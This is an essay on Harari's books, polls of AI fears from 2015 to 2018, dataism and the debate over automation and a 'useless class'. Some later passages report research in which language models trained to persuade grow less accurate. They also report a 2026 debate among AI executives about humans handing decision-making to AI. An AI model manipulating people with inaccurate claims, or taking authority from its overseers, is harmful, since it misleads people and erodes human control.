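# Yuval Noah Harari's Homo Deus and 21 Lessons for the 21st Century, and public worry about AI, 2015 to 2018

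## Harari, his two books and what people feared from AI in 2015 to 2018

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari published two bestsellers about the human future between 2015 and 2018, *Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. Both warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could deprive ordinary people of their economic value and their authority over their own lives. Harari wrote for general readers, and his books are less technical than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave a different warning about AI.

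Harari began as a specialist in medieval and military history, a field far from computers. Born in 1976 and raised in Haifa, he studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and took a doctorate at Oxford in 2002 with a thesis on Renaissance soldiers' memoirs. His early books, such as *Special Operations in the Age of Chivalry, 1100–1550*, were for other specialists. He reached a very large audience with *Sapiens: A Brief History of Humankind*, which he adapted from the twenty lectures of an undergraduate course in world history. It came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014, appeared in some 45 languages, and spent 96 consecutive weeks in the top three of the *New York Times* bestseller list.

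*Homo Deus* appeared in Hebrew in 2015, in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017, and by the end of 2018 it was available in about thirty languages. Its premise is that humanity, having pushed back famine, disease and war, will now pursue happiness, immortality and godlike powers, and that the technologies it develops to do so may make *Homo sapiens* obsolete. *21 Lessons*, published in August 2018, focuses more on the present. Its 21 essays are grouped into five parts. The first contains most of the discussion of AI and automation, and the others deal with nationalism, religion, immigration, terrorism, fake news and the search for meaning.

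### Algorithms, humanism and minds that do not feel

Harari uses the word *algorithm* in his own sense, to mean any fixed set of steps that turns information into a decision, whether it runs in a computer or in a living body. By this definition, a bank's program that takes in an applicant's records and returns a yes or a no is an algorithm, and so is whatever happens in an animal between hearing a twig snap and running away. The inclusion of living bodies matters because, if a person's feelings and choices come from such a process, an outside system with enough data and computing power could in principle predict them.

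*Humanism*, in Harari's sense, is the belief that human feelings and choices are the highest authority in politics, markets and ethics. In a February 2017 talk, transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he contrasted it with medieval Europe, where authority came from God through scripture and priests. Under humanism, voters decide who should rule, customers decide whether a car is good, and love between two men is no sin if both are happy and nobody is harmed. Harari uses the word much more broadly than most historians would, since *Homo Deus* treats liberalism and socialism as rival branches of humanism. He suspects that humanism will give way to dataism, the belief that data and its processing are the highest source of authority and value.

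He also separates *intelligence*, the ability to solve problems, from *consciousness*, the ability to feel. The two come together in people, but Harari holds that a machine could rival a human being without having feelings. History News Network's *Yuval Noah Harari's new book, "Homo Deus," claims data will destroy human freedom*, an extract from the political theorist David Runciman's review in *The Guardian*, gives Google's search engine as an example. The search engine has no desires and does not care what anyone looks for, but can predict from people's behaviour what they want before they know it themselves, which may be all an employer or advertiser needs.

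### Possibilities, and one prediction

Towards the end of the 2017 talk, Harari told his audience that what he had outlined "are not forecasts". They were possibilities, and people could still do something about them. He illustrated this with a photograph of East Asia at night from space, with South Korea full of light and North Korea black. Both countries know about electricity but chose to use it differently.

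Despite the disclaimer, Harari did make forecasts. Earlier in the same half-hour he had called it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* as we know it will disappear within a century or two, because people will use technology to turn themselves into something else. He had also called it very likely that most people who lose their work to machines would fail to move into whatever new jobs appear. Then, answering a question about the future of Israel, he said that big things are easier to predict than small ones, and gave an example he was "willing to stand behind": AI will change the job market fundamentally in the 21st century.

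This prediction is cautious because it allows a century for the change, and the job market could change fundamentally with nearly everyone still in work. Harari's better-known idea goes much further. It describes a "useless class" of people whom AI would leave unemployable and therefore without political power, which he presented as a possibility. The two claims should be judged separately when assessing him as a forecaster.

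### The fear of losing work

Opinion polls of the period often grouped together largely unrelated worries about AI. A person could fear losing a job to a machine but not think about surveillance, or fear both but dismiss the idea of human extinction as silly. Harari's own warnings are about work and control. In the talk, he rejected the idea that humans would vanish because "the robots will come and kill us".

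Americans were uneasy about what automation would do to work. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reported a survey of 4,135 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran from 1 to 15 May 2017. Respondents read a short scenario in which robots and computers "may be able to do most of the jobs" that humans do today. Some 72% were worried and 33% enthusiastic (people could be both), though only 25% were very worried. If the scenario came true, 76% expected inequality to get much worse, 75% doubted that the economy would create many new, better-paid jobs, and 64% thought people would have a hard time finding things to do with their lives. That last answer is close to Harari's worry about people with no role left.

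The same respondents were far less worried about their own jobs. While 77% found the scenario at least somewhat realistic, only 30% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would mostly do their own job within their lifetime, and 7% thought it very likely. Only 6% of adults said they had already lost a job, pay or hours because of automation. People worried mainly about others and about a later date, and the 72% were reacting to a future that the pollsters had asked them to imagine.

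Europeans gave similar answers to blunter questions. In March 2017 the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people across the member states whether they agreed with statements about robots and AI. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, 72% feared that robots may "steal people's jobs". About 74% thought that more jobs would disappear than new ones appear, a figure derived from the trend data in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). "Steal" is a loaded word, and people tend to agree with statements when asked whether they agree. The library summary of the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017) describes Europeans as seeing automation primarily as an opportunity. This is consistent with the 72% figure, since people can welcome a technology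 and still expect it to put others out of work.

Europeans became less comfortable with the idea of a robot assisting them at work between 2014 and 2017. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel compared the Eurobarometer waves of March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, which included 80,396 face-to-face interviews in 27 countries. Interviewers described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a helper on a factory floor, then asked people to rate their comfort with a robot assisting them at work from 0 to 9. The average was 5.1 in 2012, 5.0 in 2014 and 4.2 in 2017. Attitudes changed most in this setting, where a robot might compete with people. General opinion of robots slipped from 6.2 to 5.8 on a different nine-point scale but stayed favourable. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly over the same years, so Europeans were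 not simply turning against machines.

Fear that robots and AI would take jobs had eased by 2024. The European Commission reports that when the Eurobarometer returned to these questions in April and May of that year, with 26,415 respondents, 66% agreed that robots and AI steal jobs and 66% expected more jobs to disappear than to be created. Those shares had fallen by six and eight points respectively in seven years, during which chatbots had become a household product. Belief that digital technologies are good for the economy fell further, by 13 points.

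### Being watched and steered

The best evidence on the second fear is a survey from June 2018, two months before *21 Lessons* came out. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults through the polling firm YouGov and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They showed each respondent five problems, chosen at random from a list of thirteen that AI might cause, and asked how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

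Americans ranked surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties among their top concerns, together with fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks and the protection of personal data. Unemployment caused by technology was in a second group, which they rated about seven percentage points less likely and slightly less important. This order matches the urgency Harari gave these fears in some of his own writing. In a 2017 review of the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which Gulf News ran as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*, he argued that "rather crude and dumb AI" could transform society long before any superintelligent computer, provided it could predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires.

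The ranking may not reflect a settled view. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were covering privacy, cyber attacks and online manipulation heavily at the time. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, had broken that March. More than four in ten respondents had no confidence at all in Facebook to develop AI, the worst result for any organisation on the list.

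In its 2017 survey, Pew also asked about a computer program that picks job candidates with no human involved. The idea worried 67% of respondents and 22% were enthusiastic about it. Three-quarters would not want to apply for a job that used such a program. Smith and Anderson found that many who objected wanted a person to make the decision. That preference is humanism in Harari's sense, and it suggests that most people in 2017 were not ready to give humanism up.

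### Extinction

People thought an AI catastrophe was relatively unlikely in the short run. Zhang and Dafoe's thirteen problems included a "critical AI systems failure", an accident in military or infrastructure systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents placed it in the least likely group. In a separate exercise, they rated fifteen global risks and put harm from AI over the next ten years among the less likely and less damaging, well below extreme weather and cyber attacks.

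Respondents answered differently when the question had no deadline. *High-level machine intelligence*, a Center for the Governance of AI chapter on the same survey, reports a question that asked them to suppose machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and then to judge the overall long-run effect on humanity. About 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose the worst option, "extremely bad", which mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected a good outcome, and 18% did not know.

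Twelve per cent is a sizeable minority for an idea that many commentators then treated as science fiction, but the option covered anything extremely bad, so these respondents did not necessarily expect to be wiped out. Their share also cannot be compared directly with the 9% in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which was the average probability that the researchers gave to such an outcome. The median member of the public saw a 54% chance that machines of this kind would exist by 2028, yet respondents rated the danger over the same ten years as low. Perhaps they expected the harm to come later, or perhaps many of them had never thought about it before and picked something near the middle of the scale.

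### Newspapers, politicians and the effect of the books

News coverage goes back further than the polls. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to the middle of 2016 and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers labelled each paragraph for its mood and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, and over the thirty years optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of humans losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and articles about AI taking jobs increased sharply in the last few years of the period.

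The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of lost control in three decades, and one worker's label was enough to include a paragraph. However, a check on five years of Reddit posts showed the same rise. The study cannot show any trend in the fear of surveillance, because Fast and Horvitz's list of concerns had no heading for it.

Harari's complaint in 2017 that AI had "hardly registered on our political radar" looks half right. He made it in the Tegmark review, where he added that most parties, politicians and voters seemed to have no opinion about AI. At the Carnegie Council he observed that Donald Trump had spent the 2016 campaign warning that Mexicans and Chinese would take American jobs and had never mentioned robots. He had a point about campaigns, and none of the polls contradicts it. But voters did have opinions. In Pew's survey, 85% of respondents had at least heard of the idea that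 machines might take over many human jobs, and most of them disliked it. Voters knew little about AI, though. Zhang and Dafoe cite the 2017 Eurobarometer, in which fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, and in their own survey 38% either took no side on developing AI or did not know.

No survey appears to have measured how much of the worry came from Harari himself. The published results of these polls do not separate people who had read him from people who had not. The dates are also evidence against a large effect before 2017. The *New York Times* series stops before *Homo Deus* came out in English. The German and Dutch translations reached shops only a month before the Eurobarometer interviews of March 2017, and the Italian and French ones came later.

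Two findings give indirect evidence of how such books might affect readers. In Pew's survey, people who had heard a lot about automation were only slightly more worried than those who had heard nothing (76% against 69%), but they were far more enthusiastic (47% against 18%) and far more likely to find it extremely realistic. Zhang and Dafoe also ran an experiment in which some respondents read a short news article quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking on the danger to humanity of an AI arms race, but reading it did not change their views on policy. Reading a few paragraphs in a questionnaire is very different from choosing to read a 400-page book, so Harari's books may still have affected their readers, though nobody has shown that they did.

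## Dataism and the shift of authority from people to algorithms

Harari's fears about work and about control both assume that machines can come to do whatever people do. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from *Homo Deus*, argues for this in three steps:

1. Organisms are algorithms. Every animal, humans included, is a collection of organic algorithms that natural selection has shaped.
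2. The material does not affect the calculation. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
3. There is therefore no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones will never match or surpass.

Harari concludes that no human ability is permanently safe from computers, though he sets no date for when they will match any particular one. He supports this with failed predictions. Experts kept declaring tasks off limits to computers "for ever", but computers could often do them within a decade or two. Recognising faces was once a favourite example of something that babies could do and computers could not.

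### Are organisms algorithms?

Most of the criticism concerns the first step. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan objects that Harari presents it as settled science with weak references (*The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, Current Affairs, 2022). Harari writes that the dataist view, in which organisms are biochemical data processors, has already conquered most of the scientific establishment. His footnote cites four books, and Narayanan found that three of them were by a music publicist, a trend forecaster and a magazine publisher.

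In *A Big History of the Future*, the historian Hesketh links the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that evolution itself works like an algorithm. Harari does not cite Dennett and goes further, writing that a vending machine that makes tea follows an algorithm, and that the man who presses the button and drinks the tea is an algorithm too. Harari credits "the life sciences" with this conclusion, but Hesketh could find nobody but Harari who had drawn it.

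Narayanan and Hesketh are right about the references. But the idea that organisms are algorithms is less eccentric than Hesketh suggests, because many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held since the 1960s that thinking is a form of computation. Their position is serious but disputed, and Harari's mistake was to report it as a finding. Elsewhere in *Homo Deus* he admits that organisms may turn out not to be algorithms.

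The writer David Berlinski, who reviewed *Homo Deus* for Inference (2018), argued that Harari's description of emotions as algorithms is false if "algorithm" has its precise mathematical meaning and pointless if it does not. A programmer can move an algorithm from one machine to another, but nobody can move the pain of a stubbed toe into somebody else. An algorithm can also exist without ever running, while an emotion exists only if someone feels it. If the word means only that something happens in steps, calling a chemical reaction in the brain an algorithm adds nothing to a description of the reaction. Berlinski also thinks the question of whether the brain is a computer is still open, since nobody can say how neurons would carry out even addition.

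Harari answers part of this by separating intelligence from consciousness, since a machine could diagnose a disease without a doctor's feelings. But Berlinski noticed that this separation creates a difficulty. If people are only algorithms, and the material does not matter, then the right program should also feel pain in silicon. Yet Harari holds that computers have become far more intelligent without becoming conscious. He could reply that machines reach the same results by a different procedure that produces no feelings. That is consistent, but then the abacus argument applies only to results, and a machine could do everything a person does without the feelings that many people value most about being human.

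Harari's argument needs only a weaker version of its first step, that the abilities people use to work and make decisions come from physical processes that other physical systems could imitate or outdo. Events have favoured this version. Berlinski doubted in 2018 that computers were any more intelligent than in 1950, and wrote that a general learning algorithm was "not even in sight". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026.

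### From gods to feelings to data

Harari explains how a machine that can match people's judgement might also gain authority over them. To his contrast between medieval faith and humanism he adds a third stage, in which authority passes to data. His example in the Carnegie Council talk is choosing a book. In the Middle Ages, a priest would recommend the Bible. Under humanism, a customer wanders round a bookshop and follows a gut instinct. On Amazon, an algorithm recommends titles based on what that customer and millions of others have liked. Harari joked that authority is going "back to the clouds", meaning those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He sees the same pattern in education. Medieval teachers passed on what God and the great sages had said, while modern ones tell pupils to think for themselves, which makes sense only if the pupil's own judgement is the final authority.

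Harari's history, in which authority passes from God to human feelings and then to data, is too simple. Hesketh objects that the number of religious believers has grown fairly recently, a fact that Harari dismisses because he thinks religion no longer produces advances. If God's authority survived the rise of humanism, the authority of human feelings may survive the rise of data. The same person could rely on a priest for advice about marriage, a phone for traffic and their own feelings about music.

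Harari is more convincing on how the latest change happens. He argues that to gain authority, an algorithm only has to be better than the average human, who often makes terrible decisions about what to study or whom to marry and regrets them ten years later. People then learn to trust the algorithm by using it. A driver feels like turning right at a junction, but Google Maps recommends left because of a traffic jam. The driver turns right and gets stuck. Next time, the driver follows the app's directions and arrives on time. After this happens enough times, Harari said, many people no longer know how to get anywhere without the app.

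Google Maps makes it unusually easy for people to learn whether to trust an algorithm. The driver has already chosen the destination, finds out within minutes whether the advice was good, and gets hundreds of chances to compare. Someone deciding whom to marry has none of these advantages, because nobody can see how life with the other candidate would have gone, and two people may disagree about what a good marriage is. Experience should therefore lead people to hand over the choice of route quickly, but the decisions Harari cares about most slowly, if at all.

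Institutions can transfer authority to algorithms without waiting for individuals to learn to trust them. Harari described a bank that lets an algorithm refuse a loan and cannot explain the refusal, because the program finds patterns that no employee can see. The bank trusts the program because its past predictions about who would default have tended to be right. The applicant has no such experience and never chose to trust it. In an interview with The WorldPost, republished by Noema as *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari added that such a refusal might rest on some peculiarity in one person's data rather than on race or religion, and that person would have no fellow victims with whom to start a political movement.

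Harari uses the Kindle to show how much an algorithm could learn about a person. Amazon's e-reader records which pages a person reads slowly and where they give up. With face-recognition software, which already existed in 2017, it could detect when they laughed or got bored. With sensors on or inside the body, which Harari thought would probably be possible in five to ten years, it could record how each sentence affected their blood pressure. By the end of *War and Peace*, the reader would have forgotten most of the novel, but Amazon would know the reader's personality type and how to press their "emotional buttons". It could then recommend what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for.

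Narayanan doubts that body signals reveal this much. An old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat harder, and she quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who denies that facial movements have fixed emotional meanings that can be read like words. A Kindle would have some of the missing context because it would record which sentence was on the screen, and people misread one another's faces too. Still, the evidence does not support Harari's claim that Amazon would know the "exact emotional impact" of every sentence.

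Harari also tends to treat good information as if it were authority. In *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) described how the actress Angelina Jolie had a double mastectomy after a genetic test, although she felt well. According to the databases he cited, women with her mutation had an 87% probability of developing breast cancer. He wrote that she had wisely listened to the algorithms. However, the figure describes a group of women with the same mutation. It did not settle how Jolie should weigh the risk of cancer against the loss of her breasts, and she made that decision herself.

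### What dataism claims

The columnist David Brooks used the word "data-ism" before Harari did, in *The New York Times* in February 2013, as a name for the rising philosophy of the day. Brooks said this philosophy assumed that people should measure everything they can, that data filters out emotion and ideology, and that it will help to foretell the future. He called himself sceptical, but praised data for exposing false intuitions and revealing patterns that nobody had noticed. The journalist Steve Lohr published a book called *Data-ism* in 2015. Narayanan complains that Harari gives a whole chapter to the subject without acknowledging Brooks or Lohr.

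Harari greatly expanded the idea by making data the measure of value as well as the source of authority, so that anything matters only as far as it contributes to the flow of data. He treats history as a contest between data-processing systems. Thornhill (2016), in *Planet of the apps*, summarises one example from *Homo Deus*, that capitalism beat communism because it spread the processing among many people while communism centralised it. Harari also presents dataism as a promise to unite the sciences by treating a Beethoven symphony, a stock-market bubble and the flu virus as patterns of data flow. Berlinski asked in reply what the theory is, since data may be everywhere without explaining anything about symphonies or viruses.

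Three claims are easy to confuse here: that algorithms know people better than people know themselves, that people will believe they do, and that this is good. Harari is most confident about the second. In the Noema interview he said there was a good chance that the algorithms' supreme authority would be "just a myth", but that people would believe in it and hand over power voluntarily. He also said he was not calling dataism good. In his 2016 essay he had compared it with Christianity and communism, which in his view gained enormous power despite their factual mistakes.

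Harari does not always separate the claim that algorithms will know people well from his prediction that people will trust them. In 2017 he told an audience that Amazon would know "exactly who you are", without suggesting that this was a myth. Narayanan finds his position evasive because he says he is only describing what dataists believe, then adds that most scientists already agree with them. Still, evidence that algorithms know people poorly would not refute his prediction. Narayanan herself fears that people will trust algorithms, and thinks Harari is helping to persuade them.

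### How well algorithms know people

A study of Facebook "likes" is among the best evidence for Harari's claim about knowledge. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores on five broad traits, such as extraversion, from the pages and other items they had liked. Facebook friends also judged the volunteers' personalities, using a short questionnaire. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

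According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*, the computer needed 10 likes to judge personality better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes, so a spouse was still the better judge of a typical person.

These results cannot show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves, because its predictions were judged against the volunteers' own answers, and any disagreement counted as the computer's error. Even a correlation of 0.56 means the predictions accounted for only a little under a third of the variation in the scores. The friends were also at a disadvantage, since they filled in only ten items.

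Youyou and colleagues avoided this circularity in a further test, which compared how well the different personality judgements predicted things outside the questionnaire, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgements did better than the human judges', and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own personality scores. This supports Harari, because it suggests that people's likes can contain information about their lives that their descriptions of their own personalities leave out. But people know more about themselves than a score for extraversion measures. Most smokers, for example, know that they smoke and could tell a researcher who asked.

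Predicting how a life will turn out is much harder. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest with data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children born around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades and perseverance and whether the family would be evicted.

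All 160 teams did poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

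Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why. They split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, such as a child's grades, X is everything in the data about that child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is the variation in outcomes among children who look identical in the data, which no algorithm can reduce without different information about each child. The second term is the algorithm's error in estimating the average outcome for such children, and better methods or more cases can reduce it.

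The interviews showed why apparently identical children had different outcomes. One girl's father died after the last measurements, her mother became depressed and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 in the term the prediction covered, because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which no survey question had covered.

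Constant tracking of the kind Harari imagines might have picked up the neighbour and the video games, but it could not have predicted years in advance that a healthy-seeming father would die. The contest is limited evidence against Harari, because it covered six outcomes, used survey answers and tested the methods of 2017. It also did not test whether the families could have predicted their own futures any better, and Harari's standard is only that an algorithm should beat the average human. Some evidence supports him on that standard. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing American judges with a machine-learning model in bail decisions could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% with no increase in crime.

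### Hacking humans

Harari's term "hacking humans" means using data and computing power to work out what people feel and will choose, and then to manipulate them. At the Carnegie Council he gave a hypothetical example in which Facebook decides an American election by identifying 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and working out what to say to each of them, "maybe different things".

Older evidence on political advertising suggests that voters are hard to persuade. Brooks cited research on the 2004 election that found a candidate who ran 1,000 more commercials than an opponent in a county gained only 0.19 percentage points there. But those commercials were the same for every viewer and were not interactive.

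AI chatbots can do both things that commercials could not. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with almost 77,000 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The most effective methods worked largely by having the models supply a lot of information, and they also made the models less accurate.

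This supports Harari's fear of manipulation but not his explanation of how it would work. If the same large volume of facts and half-truths persuades most people, a manipulator needs to know little about them, and privacy laws would offer less protection than his account implies. The experiments did not test body sensors or years of companionship with a chatbot, so personal data may matter more in those settings.

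### Handing over decisions

Harari's prediction that people will trust algorithms could come true even if the algorithms don't deserve that trust. Employers provide some evidence of this. Narayanan wrote in 2022 that companies including McDonald's and Kraft-Heinz were using algorithms to screen job applicants, although no peer-reviewed research showed that they could predict job performance. Most Americans in Pew's 2017 survey disliked the idea of hiring by computer, but applicants have little say in how a company chooses its staff.

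By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were publicly debating whether people should willingly step aside for AI. Mills (2026) covered the debate for the news site Axios on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to the article, some people inside Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

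Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. But he also said, in an Axios story reposted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI by itself.

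The dispute is weak evidence about what the public will do, since executives have commercial reasons to sound reassuring and none of the three endorsed giving AI the highest authority. It does show that the companies building the technology had begun discussing the question Harari raised in his lectures. The executives' assurances also leave a gap. In Harari's account, people and institutions hand algorithms one task at a time because the results are better, without ever voting to be ruled by them. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government does not prevent this, since a decision about bail is both a task and an act of government.

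## The "useless class" and the future of work

A bank that lets an algorithm judge loans may no longer need the employee who used to judge them. Harari thinks algorithms could eventually replace a very large share of workers in a similar way. In *Homo Deus* he calls these people the "useless class" and writes that they would be unemployable as well as unemployed.

Members of Harari's "useless class" would be unable to find any work, because machines would do everything an employer might pay them for. This differs from what economists call technological unemployment, in which people lose their jobs to machines but can do other work, and which in the past has usually ended when they found it. Members of the useless class would not necessarily be poor, since Harari expects that technology will probably make it possible to support people who contribute nothing. The class does not include badly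 paid workers such as cleaners, because other people need their work and would notice if they went on strike.

Harari presented the idea of a "useless class" cautiously. Smith reports in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* that Harari described it "as a distant possibility" at the London launch of *Homo Deus*. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an Atlantic essay that covers the same ground as *21 Lessons*, Harari wrote that such a class "might emerge" by 2050.

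Harari's argument has five premises. A modern job uses only a few human abilities, so a machine only has to match those. Machines now compete with people in cognitive skills as well as manual ones. New jobs help only if people do them better than machines. Many people cannot retrain again and again. Finally, people will lose their political power if neither the economy nor the army needs them.

### How much of a person a job uses

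Harari argues that replacing a worker is much easier than imitating a human being. A hunter-gatherer had to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track mammoths and treat wounds with herbs, so it would be hard to design a robot that could do it all. A taxi driver or a cardiologist has a much narrower job. Harari writes that 99% of human qualities are redundant in most modern jobs, a figure best read as rhetoric.

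To show how many jobs are exposed, Harari cites *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. He adds a deadline of 2033, and gives telemarketers and insurance underwriters a 99% probability of losing their jobs to algorithms by then, compared with 97% for cashiers and 0.7% for archaeologists.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about, judging whether state-of-the-art equipment with enough data could do every task in the job. They then trained a statistical model on nine characteristics of those jobs, such as the manual dexterity, originality and persuasion they require, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in that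 group.

The 99% for telemarketers is therefore the probability the model assigned to telemarketing being a job machines could do, not the chance that telemarketers will be out of work by a particular year. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. Their time frame was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". In their tests, the model was quite good at reproducing hand labels it had not been trained on, but this shows only that the researchers' judgements were consistent.

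Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected to classifying whole occupations as either automatable or not. They used a survey of the tasks individual workers perform in 21 countries. People with the same job title often do different tasks, and many in supposedly high-risk occupations spend part of their time dealing with others face to face. They estimated that only 9% of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

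This is a good reply to Harari's first premise. A job may use very few human abilities, but if machines lack one of them, the employer still needs a person. However, the share of jobs at risk could be higher than 9%. Arntz and colleagues built on Frey and Osborne's approach, so their estimate depends on what experts in 2013 thought machines could do.

### Machines that compete with minds

Harari accepts that people have long feared machines would cause mass unemployment, and that this never happened. He thinks AI may be different. Older machines competed with humans mainly in manual skills, so people could move into cognitive work. AI competes in cognitive skills too, and Harari knows of no third kind of skill in which humans will always have an edge.

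Dividing all skills into manual and cognitive hides differences in how hard they are to automate. Frey and Osborne identified three obstacles to automation: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence. Plumbing under a sink, for example, is manual work that machines are still bad at. But some of the obstacles have weakened faster than Frey and Osborne expected. They counted persuasion among the skills that protect a job, and language models can now change people's minds about politics. They also ranked engineering among the safest fields because it takes creativity, but Anthropic now has its own model write most of its code. Harari's premise that no skill is safe forever looks stronger than it did in 2018, but it includes no date, so it can't tell us what will happen by 2050.

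Doctors were one of Harari's favourite examples. At the Carnegie Council he compared medicine with the army, which has replaced millions of ordinary soldiers with small professional forces and drones. He suggested that medicine might likewise keep an elite to research new treatments while AI did the diagnosing and recommending, which he said is "what most doctors do".

Harari was right about the direction of change in diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and argue before settling on an answer. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system solved 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Doctors solved 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and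 the doctors 47%.

The doctors in the comparison were generalists, and 박 notes that a real hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. But Harari expected AI to replace family doctors, so generalists are the relevant comparison for his prediction. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better.

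None of this means doctors have lost their jobs. They also examine patients, explain choices and take responsibility for mistakes. US health care added 17,000 jobs in November 2026 while total employment fell, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). That figure includes nurses, porters and receptionists, so it is weak evidence about doctors in particular.

### How long partnerships last

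Harari expected people to keep their jobs for a few decades by working with AI, in teams that would outperform both humans and computers working alone. He used chess to argue that this might not last. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone. By 2018, Harari wrote, computers had become so good that their human partners had lost their value.

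Harari illustrated this with AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess in four hours by playing against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. The match was between two machines, so it did not test whether a human partner would have helped either of them.

In *A New Useless Class?*, the blogger Jason Collins (2018) thought Harari was, if anything, too optimistic about teams of humans and machines. He pointed out that most people were worse than chess computers decades before Kasparov lost, and would only have made the computer play worse by interfering. He added that successful partnerships seem to be the exception in other fields too. He admitted that the evidence was underdeveloped, but in most of it, a person given an algorithm was more likely to worsen its results than to improve them.

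If Collins is right, the chess teams that Harari described were never a model for ordinary workers, because only rare experts could contribute. But chess also suits machines unusually well, because its rules never change and everyone agrees on who won. A social worker and an AI system deciding whether a child is safe at home have no fixed rules or agreed measure of success, and the social worker may know things that nobody has entered into the system.

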